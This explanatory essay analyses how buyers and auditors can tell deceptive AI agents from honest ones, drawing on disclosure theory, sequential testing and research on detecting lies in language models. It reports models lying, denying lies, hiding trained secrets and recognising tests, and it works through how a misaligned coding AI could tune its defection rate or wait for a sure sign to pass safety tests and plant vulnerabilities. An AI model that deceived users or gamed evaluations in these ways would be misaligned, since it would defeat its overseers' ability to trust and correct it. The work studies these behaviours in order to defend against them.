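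Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator can run one secret test. After a pass, it would like to run a test that reveals the truth and show the result only if the offer is sound, to turn a trial order into a full one. But it would then show results for half of the sound offers, so when a pass comes with no further result, the buyer's belief that the offer is sound falls to 15/75, or 0.2, and the buyer refuses. According to the formula that Dai and colleagues derive for this kind of case, the operator can earn at most about 1.58 in any equilibrium, compared with 0.9 if it reveals everything.

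The buyer may even benefit from knowing nothing about the limit. Dai and colleagues prove that if it can't rule out any number of secret tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything in its first experiment. In that equilibrium, the receiver assumes the worst that the published results allow, so anything short of proof is useless to the sender. The buyer in the running example would then gain 0.3 per offer, although the equilibrium in which it gains nothing remains.

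### Offering to tell the truth

The operator in these examples chose its policy before it knew what it was selling. Suppose instead that each seller has its own operator, which already knows whether the offer is sound and can bind its agent to answer truthfully. The buyer can verify whether an agent is bound.

Only an operator with a sound offer gains by binding its agent, because the agent will say "none" and the buyer will believe it. The buyer can therefore treat an unbound agent as deceptive, and it learns each seller's type from whether the operator offers to commit, before asking any questions. The buyer then accepts the 30 sound offers and gains 0.3 per seller.

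The reasoning comes from work on disclosure. In one application in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the withheld information is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Economists call this unraveling, because it can proceed from the top down. Suppose products are worth 90, 60 or 30, equally common, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody disclosed, every seller would get 60, so sellers of the best products would disclose. The remaining products would then be worth 45 on average, so sellers of the middling ones would disclose too, leaving only the worst undisclosed. When offers are only sound or unsound, unraveling takes just one step.

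A verified promise of truthfulness is harder for the buyer to dismiss than the bond in the earlier example, because if an agent that can't lie says "none," its offer must be sound.

Unraveling can still fail. If 60% of offers were sound, the buyer would accept unbound agents by default, so in one equilibrium no operator would bind its agent. If many honest operators lack the means to bind their agents, an agent may also be unbound for an innocent reason. With 60% sound offers and four in five operators unable to commit, unbound agents would represent 48 sound offers and 40 unsound ones of every 100 offers, and the buyer would accept them all.

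Suppose operators can also bind their agents to a partly truthful policy, vouching for unsound offers three times in seven, and all of them choose it. Sound sellers already make a sale every time, so they gain nothing by switching to complete truthfulness, and unsound sellers would lose by it. This is therefore also an equilibrium, and the buyer gains nothing from it. Sound sellers have a reason to switch only if removing the buyer's remaining doubts is profitable, for instance because a more confident buyer orders more, as Milgrom's buyer does.

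People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Fréchette and colleagues cite experiments in which receivers weren't skeptical enough when senders revealed nothing, so senders revealed less. They also cite field studies in which unraveling failed for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. A buyer's software could apply the rule that an unbound agent has something to hide.

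### Could the buyer verify the commitment?

All of this depends on the buyer being able to check the commitment. If the buyer can't, an operator loses nothing by falsely saying "my agent always tells the truth," so every deceptive operator will say it.

If the operator published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, the buyer could run the model. But the agent's policy also depends on the operator's instructions, the documents the agent can read and any software that edits its replies, so the operator would have to publish these too. Even a buyer with the complete system would have to test it, because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will answer in every conversation.

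Logs of past conversations show how an agent answered real buyers, some of whom later found out whether it had told the truth. But the operator can leave out the conversations that went badly. If an outside party numbered every conversation, the buyer could see any gaps and would know how many records existed. Dai and colleagues find that secrecy does no harm when the buyer knows this number. Even complete logs describe only past behavior, and the operator may have changed the agent since.

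Attestation addresses that last problem. Hardware in the operator's computer signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, and the buyer compares this with the version the operator published or an auditor examined in private. The buyer has to trust the hardware's maker and know that it is talking to that computer. Attestation can confirm that the policy is the one promised, but not that the policy is honest, so it needs to be combined with published weights or an audit.

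The verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each operator promises complete truthfulness, and the buyer thinks that promise holds with probability ρ, regardless of the offer's quality. If the promise fails, the agent vouches for every offer.

| Chance that the promise holds | Belief after "none" | Buyer's gain per seller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0 |
| 57% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
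| 90% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The buyer needs to estimate how likely the operator is to keep its promise when the offer is unsound. Operators with something to hide have the most reason to break their promises, so a spot check of operators in general may make the buyer too confident.

Even if the buyer can perfectly verify the operator's commitment to truthful answers, the operator can still gain by controlling what its agent knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates some innocent people, then reports the result truthfully. An operator could likewise choose an inspection that passes every sound offer and three in seven unsound ones, and tell its agent only the result. When an offer passes, the agent can truthfully say that the inspection found no defect. The operator again sells 60% of offers, and the buyer gains nothing. To prevent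 this, the buyer would have to choose the inspection, or make sure that the agent has access to everything the operator knows and that the operator hasn't avoided finding out more.

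## What can questions reveal about a policy that does not adapt?

Many operators publish no policy and plan no strategy. They set up an agent once, and it answers every buyer by the same rule. Suppose nobody has tuned that rule against the present buyer, and the agent doesn't try to work out what this buyer wants to hear. A deceptive agent may then answer differently from an honest one, even where it could copy the honest agent's answers without any loss, because nobody has made it copy them. The buyer then has the statistical problem of deciding from a series of answers which of two rules produced them.

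### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose honest agents say "yes" to a certain probe 50% of the time and deceptive ones 60% of the time. The probe could be a harmless question unrelated to defects, if sales training happened to affect how agents answer it. The buyer knows both rates from earlier sellers who were later found to be honest or deceptive.

A 30% belief that the agent is honest means odds of 3 to 7. Each answer multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the honest type's probability of giving that answer divided by the deceptive type's. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a "yes" subtracts 0.182 from the logarithm of the odds and a "no" adds 0.223. An honest agent gives both answers equally often, so it adds 0.0204 per answer on average.

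A belief of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To get there from 3 to 7, the logarithm has to rise by 3.79, which takes an honest agent an average of

3.79 / 0.0204 ≈ 186 answers

The true average is a few answers higher, because the last answer usually pushes the belief slightly past the target. Halving the gap between how often the two types say "yes" roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. If deceptive agents said "yes" 55% of the time instead of 60%, the buyer would need about 755 answers, and at 51% it would need about 19,000.

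In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that sets an upper and a lower limit for the odds and stops when they reach either one. If a buyer accepts when its belief that a seller is honest reaches 95% and refuses when it falls to 5%, then out of 100 sellers it accepts about 26 of the 30 honest ones and one or two of the 70 deceptive ones, for a gain of 0.25 per seller. The test takes an average of about 151 answers from an honest seller and 98 from a deceptive one. A buyer who asked every seller the same number of questions would need about 250 answers from each to be equally accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer answers on average, whichever type of seller the buyer faces.

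Reaching a belief of 0.5 takes an honest agent only about 42 answers, but a buyer who accepted at that point would gain nothing.

All of this depends on the two rates being right for this seller. With the ratios above, any agent that says "yes" more than 55% of the time will eventually look deceptive. If a new operator's honest agents say "yes" 57% of the time, further questions will make the buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion that they are deceptive.

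### Fresh copies and long conversations

The calculation treats each answer as an independent draw, but in a single conversation the agent reads its earlier answers before giving the next one. Suppose it chooses its first answer at the usual rates and then repeats it to stay consistent. After 17 "no"s in a row, a buyer who assumed independence would be 95% confident that the agent is honest. The correct figure is 35%, because the last 16 answers carried no information. That buyer would accept half of the honest agents and 40% of the deceptive ones, and lose an average of 0.13 per seller.

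Milder dependence between answers also increases the number the buyer needs. If an agent repeats its previous answer nine times in ten and draws a fresh one otherwise, the buyer needs about 3,500 answers instead of 186.

The buyer can still use Bayes' rule when the answers aren't independent, by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of each answer given everything said before it. But then the buyer has to know how each type answers after each history, and 20 yes-or-no answers can make more than a million histories, almost none of which past sellers will have produced.

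The difficulty disappears if the buyer can reset the agent to the same point before every probe. All the answers then follow the same history, and the buyer needs to know only one rate for each type. Some lie detectors for language models work this way, asking each follow-up question from the same saved point. Running a fresh copy for each probe has the same effect. An outside buyer can come close by opening new conversations, provided the agent keeps no notes between them. Alternatively, 186 buyers could ask one question each and pool their results, if the operator did not change the agent in the meantime.

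Fresh copies help only if the answers are partly random. An agent that always picks its most probable reply will give the same answer all 186 times if it gets the same probe from the same starting point. The buyer then needs 186 different probes and has to know how the types differ on each.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

Resets also let a questioner try two probes from the same starting point. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) shows how much this can matter. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, each input moves the machine to a new state, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore proved that there is a machine for which every pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment can always determine the starting state. The input that would separate one pair of states sends another pair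 to the same state, and no later input can separate that pair.

A very simple sales agent can have the same property. Suppose that of the 70 unsound offers in every 100, 35 have a cracked bearing and 35 a worn motor. Every agent answers the first technical question candidly and gives stock replies after that. If the buyer asks about the bearing first, it exposes the 35 cracked ones. That leaves 30 sound offers and 35 worn motors, so the buyer's belief that a remaining offer is sound is 0.46, and it refuses them all. Asking about the motor first is no better, and without a reset, no number of further questions helps. With one reset, the buyer can ask each question first and gain the full 0.3 per seller.

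Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results. So an agent might behave like an honest one for exactly as many questions as the buyer asks. A limit on the number of states rules this out in principle, but the search can still be impractically long. Suppose an agent, like a combination lock, admits a defect only after one particular sequence of 20 probes, with two possible probes at each step, and starts over after a wrong one. The buyer then has about a million possible sequences to search.

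Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, gave the first provably efficient methods for learning an unknown machine without a reset (the journal version followed in 1993). Schapire (1991), in *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms*, compares the learner to a robot that has to discover the structure of unfamiliar surroundings by experiment.

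Their main tool is a homing sequence, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs identify the machine's final state. Every finite machine has one. Suppose an agent switches between a chatty mode and a guarded one, and its reply to "Can you confirm the price?" shows which mode it is in afterwards. The buyer can't put the agent into the chatty mode, but it can keep asking about the price until the reply shows that the agent is there, then try a probe, and later try a different probe from the same mode. The learner works out a homing sequence along the way, so it doesn't need to know one beforehand.

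The method also needs a teacher, who supplies a counterexample whenever the learner's model of the machine is wrong. Without one, a learner could go on believing that the combination lock was an ordinary honest agent. For a buyer, the nearest thing to a teacher is another customer who has discovered a lie. Rivest and Schapire remove the need for a teacher for one class of machines, permutation automata, in which no input sends two different states to the same state. Repeating an input enough times returns such a machine to its earlier state, so an experiment never destroys information.

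These methods work poorly on an agent that sees the full transcript. The transcript is part of the agent's state and only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. Rivest and Schapire guarantee a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, but 20 yes-or-no answers already allow about a million states. An agent that sees only the last ten messages is easier to study. If it keeps no other memory, it returns to the same state whenever it and the buyer repeat the same ten routine messages.

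### Frozen weights

An agent may adapt its answers to the buyer even if the operator assures the buyer that the model's weights are frozen, meaning that training is over and they no longer change. A chess program responds to every move, though its code doesn't change during the game. The weights fix a rule that maps each history to an answer, and that rule may include working out what this buyer suspects and replying accordingly. If the rule amounts to answering as an honest agent would, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the buyer's belief stays at 30% however many copies it questions.

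If the buyer has access to fresh copies of the agent, it can look for this kind of adaptation by putting the same probe to all of them, after hinting to only some that the buyer holds an inspection record. If the rate of "yes" answers differs between the two groups, the agent is responding to what it infers about the buyer, but if the rates match, it may still be responding to cues that the buyer didn't vary.

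Even an agent that infers nothing may be the product of a process that favored passing tests. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with evolving, self-copying digital organisms. The researchers wanted to keep out fast replicators, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. Weeds have come to resemble crops in the same way, because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different.

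Selection of this kind can work quickly on sales agents. Suppose one in ten deceptive agents happens to say "yes" half the time, as honest ones do, while the rest say it 60% of the time. Of the 70 deceptive agents, 7 look honest on this probe. Wald's test accepts about 6 of them and only about one of the other 63, so roughly five in six of the deceptive agents that still make sales are ones the test can't detect. If the operators of the failed agents copy the successful ones, the probe soon stops working. This can happen without any agent reasoning about the buyer or any operator knowing which habit made the difference.

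### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

Capable AI systems may take the tests into account when choosing how often to misbehave. Kovařík and colleagues analyze a company that wants to know whether its new coding assistant will plant security holes. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. It can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing vulnerable code. The company first runs 1,000 tests. It gives the AI 10,000 real tasks only if it finds no defection in those tests.

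They begin with a naive use of the likelihood-ratio test, which assumes that a misaligned AI would defect on a fixed 1% of tasks. Such an AI would get through 1,000 tests without defecting with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so after a clean run the odds that the AI is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

Now let the AI choose its defection rate p, and suppose it can't distinguish tests from real tasks or remember earlier ones. It has to use the same p everywhere. Count a defection on a real task as worth 1 to the AI, compliance on a real task as worth u, and being kept out of use as worth 0. The AI's expected payoff per real task is the probability of passing times what it then gets:

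(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [p + (1 − p)u]

If the AI gains nothing from complying, u is 0 and the payoff is p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. A higher p means more defections if the company uses the AI, but makes the company less likely to use it. The payoff is highest at p = 1/1,001. The AI then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if it passes, it plants about 10 security holes in its 10,000 real tasks. A clean run raises the company's belief that the AI is aligned from 50% to only 73%.

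More tests would hardly change the 37%, because the AI would lower its defection rate to match, but they would reduce the damage. With 10,000 tests, an AI that passed would plant about one hole instead of ten.

The result is very sensitive to u, as the formula for the best p shows:

| What complying is worth to the AI (a defection is worth 1) | Best defection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Security holes in 10,000 real tasks if it passes |
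|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |

An AI that even slightly dislikes complying won't hide for long, since there is no point in passing the tests if it then has to do mostly good work. An AI that benefits slightly from complying behaves well everywhere, because it doesn't want to risk losing the job. The 37% applies only to the narrow case between them, where the AI is nearly indifferent to complying.

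If a misaligned AI can recognize every test, it complies in all of them and defects on every real task. Its test results are then identical to an aligned AI's, so the tests reveal nothing about which one the company has. They still show that the AI can write secure code, since it can't fake an ability it lacks.

### Waiting for a sure sign

Between these extremes, an AI might only occasionally see something that proves where it is. The analysis of this case comes from Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, the paper on which this part of the evaluation game builds. Suppose a fraction q of real tasks contain a sign that could never appear in a test, such as a payment that has demonstrably gone through. The AI always defects when it sees the sign. When it doesn't, and u is 0, its best probability of complying after N tests' worth of risk is

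[N/(N + 1)] / (1 − q), or 1 if that is smaller

With 1,000 tests, this reaches 1 once the sign appears in one real task in 1,001. The AI then complies unless it is certain, and it passes every test.

| Number of tests | Chance of passing, no signs | Chance of passing, sign in 1 of 1,000 real tasks | Holes in 10,000 real tasks if it passes, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 39% | 909 |
| 100 | 37% | 41% | 99 |
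| 500 | 37% | 61% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 100% | 10 |

When such signs exist, going from 100 tests to 1,000 lowers the chance of catching the AI from 59% to zero. The company is still better off with 1,000 tests, because the AI then holds back on every task it isn't sure about. The expected number of holes falls from about 40 to about 10, counting the cases where the company catches the AI. Running more than 1,000 tests brings no further benefit, and a clean run is no evidence of alignment.

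Signs that give away the tests have a different effect. Suppose the AI recognizes 99% of the 1,000 tests and nothing marks a real task as real. It complies in the tests it recognizes and treats any unmarked task as a good opportunity to plant a hole. By the same paper's formula, it still passes 37% of the time, but it then plants holes in about 10% of its real tasks, as if the company had run only ten tests. Making the existing tests more realistic would help this company more than adding new ones.

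Hints that fall short of proof do less harm. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still catch a misaligned AI almost surely if it would rather stay out of use than comply, and if every hint it might see in real use also appears in some tests. Such an AI must defect after at least one hint, since otherwise it would gain nothing from being in use, and enough tests will almost surely include that hint.

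### Memory and commitment

Chen and colleagues focus on an AI with this dislike of complying, and their model can be restated in the buyer's terms. Suppose the buyer is now hiring agents for a single job instead of buying a machine. Thirty percent of agents will do the job properly, which gives the buyer a payoff of 1. The other 70% would like to sabotage it, which gives the buyer −1 and the agent 1. These agents get −1 if they do the job properly.

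If agents can't tell a test from the job and forget each test afterwards, one test raises the buyer's gain from 0 to 0.21 per agent. A saboteur's best plan is to do good work a quarter of the time, so three in four saboteurs fail the test. Two tests raise the gain to 0.27 and three raise it to 0.29, close to the maximum of 0.3. The buyer doesn't have to commit to anything in advance, because it wants to hire only the agents with a clean record.

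The copying argument fails here because the agent can't tell the test from the job. If it imitates an honest agent in the test, it has to do so on the job as well, and it would rather not have the job on those terms. The seller of a defective machine, however, still loses nothing by having its agent answer "none" in every conversation, real or simulated, so erasing the agent's memory wouldn't produce any admissions.

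This result does not hold if the agent remembers its tests. Suppose the buyer will never run more than ten tests. A saboteur that remembers ten tests knows that the next task is the job, and sabotages it. Because a saboteur has reason to behave well until then, ten good results leave the buyer's belief at 30%, and the buyer doesn't hire. The tenth task is then the last one that could be the job, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to each earlier task back to the first. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, a buyer whose agents remember does no better than if it had decided on its prior belief.

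With commitment, such a buyer can hide from the agents which task is the real job. It secretly draws a number of tests from 0 to 99 at random and hires any agent that passes that many. A saboteur's best plan is to sabotage the first task, which is the job only one time in a hundred, so the buyer gains 0.293 per agent. But when the buyer draws 0, it has to hire an agent without testing it, at an average loss of 0.4, and it will then want to run a test first.

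Commitment can also make saboteurs worth hiring. If sabotage were worth 3 to them instead of 1, they would be willing to do good work up to 75% of the time for a chance at the job. The buyer could run many tests on forgetful agents and promise to hire any that did well in just under 75% of them. Saboteurs would meet that standard and be worth almost 0.5 each, so the buyer would gain nearly 0.65 per agent, more than twice what it could get by identifying and refusing them. Without the promise, the buyer can't get more than 0.3, because if saboteurs were worth hiring, it would hire them whatever their results, and they would have no reason to do good work.

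These calculations assume that the AI finds its best strategy, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that this is NP-hard in general for a forgetful agent, and that a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. Faster methods still found strategies that no small change would improve, so the difficulty of the problem may not protect a tester.

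An outside buyer usually can't arrange to question an agent that forgets earlier questions, or identical copies of one agent. An auditor could ask for a copy of the whole system to run on its own machines. The auditor could then restore the starting state before each test, and the operator couldn't pass information from one test to the next.

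## How do language models behave under questioning?

An early experiment on catching language models in lies relied on resets. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, to lie about some facts and tell the truth about others. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right one when asked normally. After each answer, they asked the same 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some mentioned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no right answer, including one in an invented language.

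Pacchiardi and colleagues used 1,792 examples to train a logistic regression, a standard way of turning many such answers into one probability, to recognize which answers tend to follow a lie. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Why the model lied | AUC |
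|---|---|
| Instructions to lie, on new topics or in new wording | 0.99 or more |
| Instructions to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| A role with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson's | 0.76 |
| A user suggested the wrong answer | 0.42 |

The third row is closest to the running example. In one of its 52 role-plays, the model sells a phone with a short battery life and the customer asks about the battery. If the scores of honest and deceptive sellers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 would let the buyer accept 36% of honest sellers and 9% of deceptive ones. The buyer would gain about 0.05 per seller, out of a possible 0.30.

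These results support the assumption behind the statistical tests of a fixed policy, since the lying models often didn't copy truthful ones even where they could have done so freely. But the results provide little evidence about how models behave over a conversation. To keep the answers from influencing one another, the researchers asked each question directly after the suspected lie, recorded the answer, and reset the conversation to that point before asking the next one. They left asking questions in series to future work.

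The detector seems to pick up a disposition to keep lying. Its scores closely tracked how often the model lied in later answers, and it could miss a lie if the model was told to be truthful from then on. That may be why it failed when models merely agreed with a user's mistake. These findings also suggest that an agent with one defect to hide and no reason to lie about anything else would be harder to catch. In the role-plays, a detector that used only the factual questions scored 0.53, barely better than guessing.

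GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", and it maintained its lies in more than 80% of follow-up answers. This fits the theory's assumption that the answerer loses nothing by denying a lie. The detector also did not flag honest mistakes. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's answers with wrong ones, the model's later replies still looked honest. The method would therefore miss an agent like Mittal's, which is mistaken about its own competence.

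### Lies that come from training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried the unrelated questions and three other detectors on newer models. They first told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, so greater capability doesn't by itself make a model a better liar, at least when it lies on instruction.

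Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One of these models treats the user as female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Such a model is lying only if it holds the belief it denies, and the researchers had found little evidence of such beliefs in most of the seven earlier families of models trained to lie that they examined. They therefore kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the secrets affected the models' behavior on unfamiliar tasks. For example, when a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model that treats the user as female uses the feminine verb form.

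The table gives each median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. A probe here is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text.

| Detector | What it has to see | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.85 | 0.50 |
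| Probe on the statement itself | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |

If a detector is right about honest and deceptive sellers at the same rate, x, the buyer in the running example gains 0.3x − 0.7(1 − x) = x − 0.7 per seller. An accuracy of 0.85 is then worth 0.15 per seller, and an accuracy of 0.70 or less is worth nothing. All three detectors are less than 0.70 accurate on the trained liars.

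They failed even though each had learned from examples produced by the same model it was judging. In those examples the model was following instructions to be honest or to deceive, and its trained secrets evidently looked different. The calculation with 186 answers assumed that the buyer knows how often each type gives each answer. These results show that this assumption can be badly wrong when the buyer learned those frequencies from a different kind of liar than the one being questioned.

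Training explains only part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave models the gender secret through instructions alone. The unrelated questions and the statement probe still scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of secret however the model acquires it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same models, which suggests that training had weakened it.

The fourth detector was another language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, which an outside buyer rarely sees. It scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

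### What an outsider can see

The unrelated questions work better if the questioner can see the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", not just its answers. Using those probabilities, Pacchiardi and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.42 to 0.74 for models that agreed with a user's mistake. They suggested that a questioner who sees only text could estimate the probabilities by sampling the same answer many times, but didn't test this. Repeated sampling would again require something like a reset.

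*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what each level of access adds. Its auditor asks no follow-up questions and trains a small network to label single replies as honest or false. The training transcripts come from four open models, some of which were instructed to deceive. The last column below applies the same bell-curve assumption to the running example.

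| What the auditor sees | Labeled transcripts | AUC | Buyer's gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| One internal layer | 100 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| One internal layer | 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| All sampled layers, but new kinds of lie | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model came from the layer closest to the output. With only the text of the reply, results ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. So a buyer may learn a good deal from text alone if it has thousands of labeled examples of the same kind of lie from the same model.

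The last row shows the results without such examples. In one of the new kinds of lie, the model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts usually made the detector slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because it overfit to the familiar ones. An auditor who demands access to a model's internals can therefore still be deceived by new kinds of lie.

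In most of these experiments, researchers told or trained the models to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3, for example, often gives false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gives correct ones, so it has the knowledge. The researchers asked 90 questions on censored topics, ten times each.

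No method removed all the false answers, but some that helped require only text. Putting 16 of the model's own truthful answers on other subjects into the conversation made its replies more truthful. Asking the censored model to judge whether its own replies were false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Having the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat was also effective, but it requires control over the model's raw input, which someone questioning a seller's agent wouldn't normally have.

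Casademunt and colleagues use a measure they call "interrogation", which pools ten independent answers to the same question. This is closer to questioning ten fresh copies of a model than to cross-examining one agent. Their results suggest that a policy trained to hide something from everybody can leak information about it when a questioner samples the policy repeatedly, as the analysis of fixed policies assumed.

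### Questions in series

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent had to tell the truth and the other could lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions, and each agent saw only its own conversation. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and their instructions said that the agent found guilty would be shut off, which gave both an incentive to convince the player.

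Players identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of the 415 completed games, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Those who used all eight questions did no better, at 56.4%. In about two-thirds of games, players asked both agents mostly the same questions, which is the obvious way to look for a discrepancy. But the questions overlapped almost as much in lost games as in won games.

Players accused an agent directly in 37% of games. They were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest. With this many games, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, and some of these players may have already settled on the wrong agent. Still, the result is what one would expect if agents can see how they are being tested. A guilty agent can work out from an accusation what to deny, and the accusation contains nothing for it to contradict. Questions about specific facts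 of the case, such as access logs, didn't help either, perhaps because both agents knew those facts equally well.

The deceptive agent answered the player with a question three times as often as the other agent, hedged in 30% of its answers compared with 17%, and wrote slightly less. A logistic regression based on such habits identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time. The instruction to deceive therefore didn't produce full pooling, even in series and without evidence, but the players missed most of the difference between the agents.

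A buyer couldn't count on doing as well, because the players knew that exactly one of the two agents was deceptive and could compare them, whereas a buyer faces one agent at a time. The regression was also trained on games played by the same model under the same instructions. An operator who knew about the regression could try telling its agent not to hedge or ask questions back.

Longer and more flexible questioning might uncover more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, searched for conversations that brought out particular unwanted behaviors on three tasks. Methods that learned from the model's replies succeeded 45%, 19% and 77% of the time, while conversations taken from existing test sets produced few or no failures. This supports letting the questioner choose each probe based on earlier answers. But provoking failures is different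 from working out whether an answer is true, and the methods needed a few thousand queries, which a sales agent's operator would probably notice.

### Do models deceive whenever it pays?

In the theory, a deceptive type lies if lying earns it more. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight leading models behave when they can gain by keeping quiet. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and larger groups get nothing. The fourth is a "death room", where anyone who enters loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and its instructions treat the information as secret. The others don't know that anyone has it.

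Casey and colleagues count an informed agent as deceptive if it steers others into the bad room or stays silent. By that measure, the informed agent was deceptive in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A company's more capable models were no more honest than its less capable ones. Because the rate varied so much between models, a buyer who knew only the payoffs would have little idea how often to expect deception, and knowing which model the seller uses would help.

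However, the honest models may not have given up much. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of all games, and this hardly depended on whether it had warned the others. So the 6% figure doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Terra would admit to a defect if doing so would lose its operator a sale.

A second version of the game is closer to the buyer's position, because everyone knows that one of the four has the information. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but remained high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Outright false statements, however, appeared in 42 games, up from 1. In 39 of those, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

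Casey and colleagues suspect that the agents disclosed more because the others pressed them to say who knew. If so, the same pressure led some models to tell the truth and others to lie more openly, though the game had no penalty for a false denial. An analysis that gives every deceptive type the same aims would not capture that difference.

Agents also did worse when they doubted honest warnings. In the first version, 44% of the agents that openly doubted an honest warning from the informed agent went into the bad room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Once everyone knew that somebody was informed, honest warnings almost always worked.

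### What models infer from a probe

The third step of the game assumes that the answerer sees the probe and can adapt to it. Models can recognize many tests as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The four open models had AUCs of about 0.8, and the leading closed models also did far better than chance.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, describes how Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within a few months.

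This matters most when a buyer hides probes in ordinary work, because an agent that suspects most unusual tasks are tests may behave well on all of them.

Whether suspicion changes what a model does is harder to establish. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an investigator review transcripts of its audits using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how the choices changed or by how much.

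Direct experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model's thoughts about being tested change its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such thoughts had little effect on how open models behaved. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that these thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

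Models may respond partly to what they think a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI, using tasks in which an agent runs into a warning or a restriction. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. A correct description and a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the purpose wrong. So a model that notices it is being tested doesn't necessarily do better on the test.

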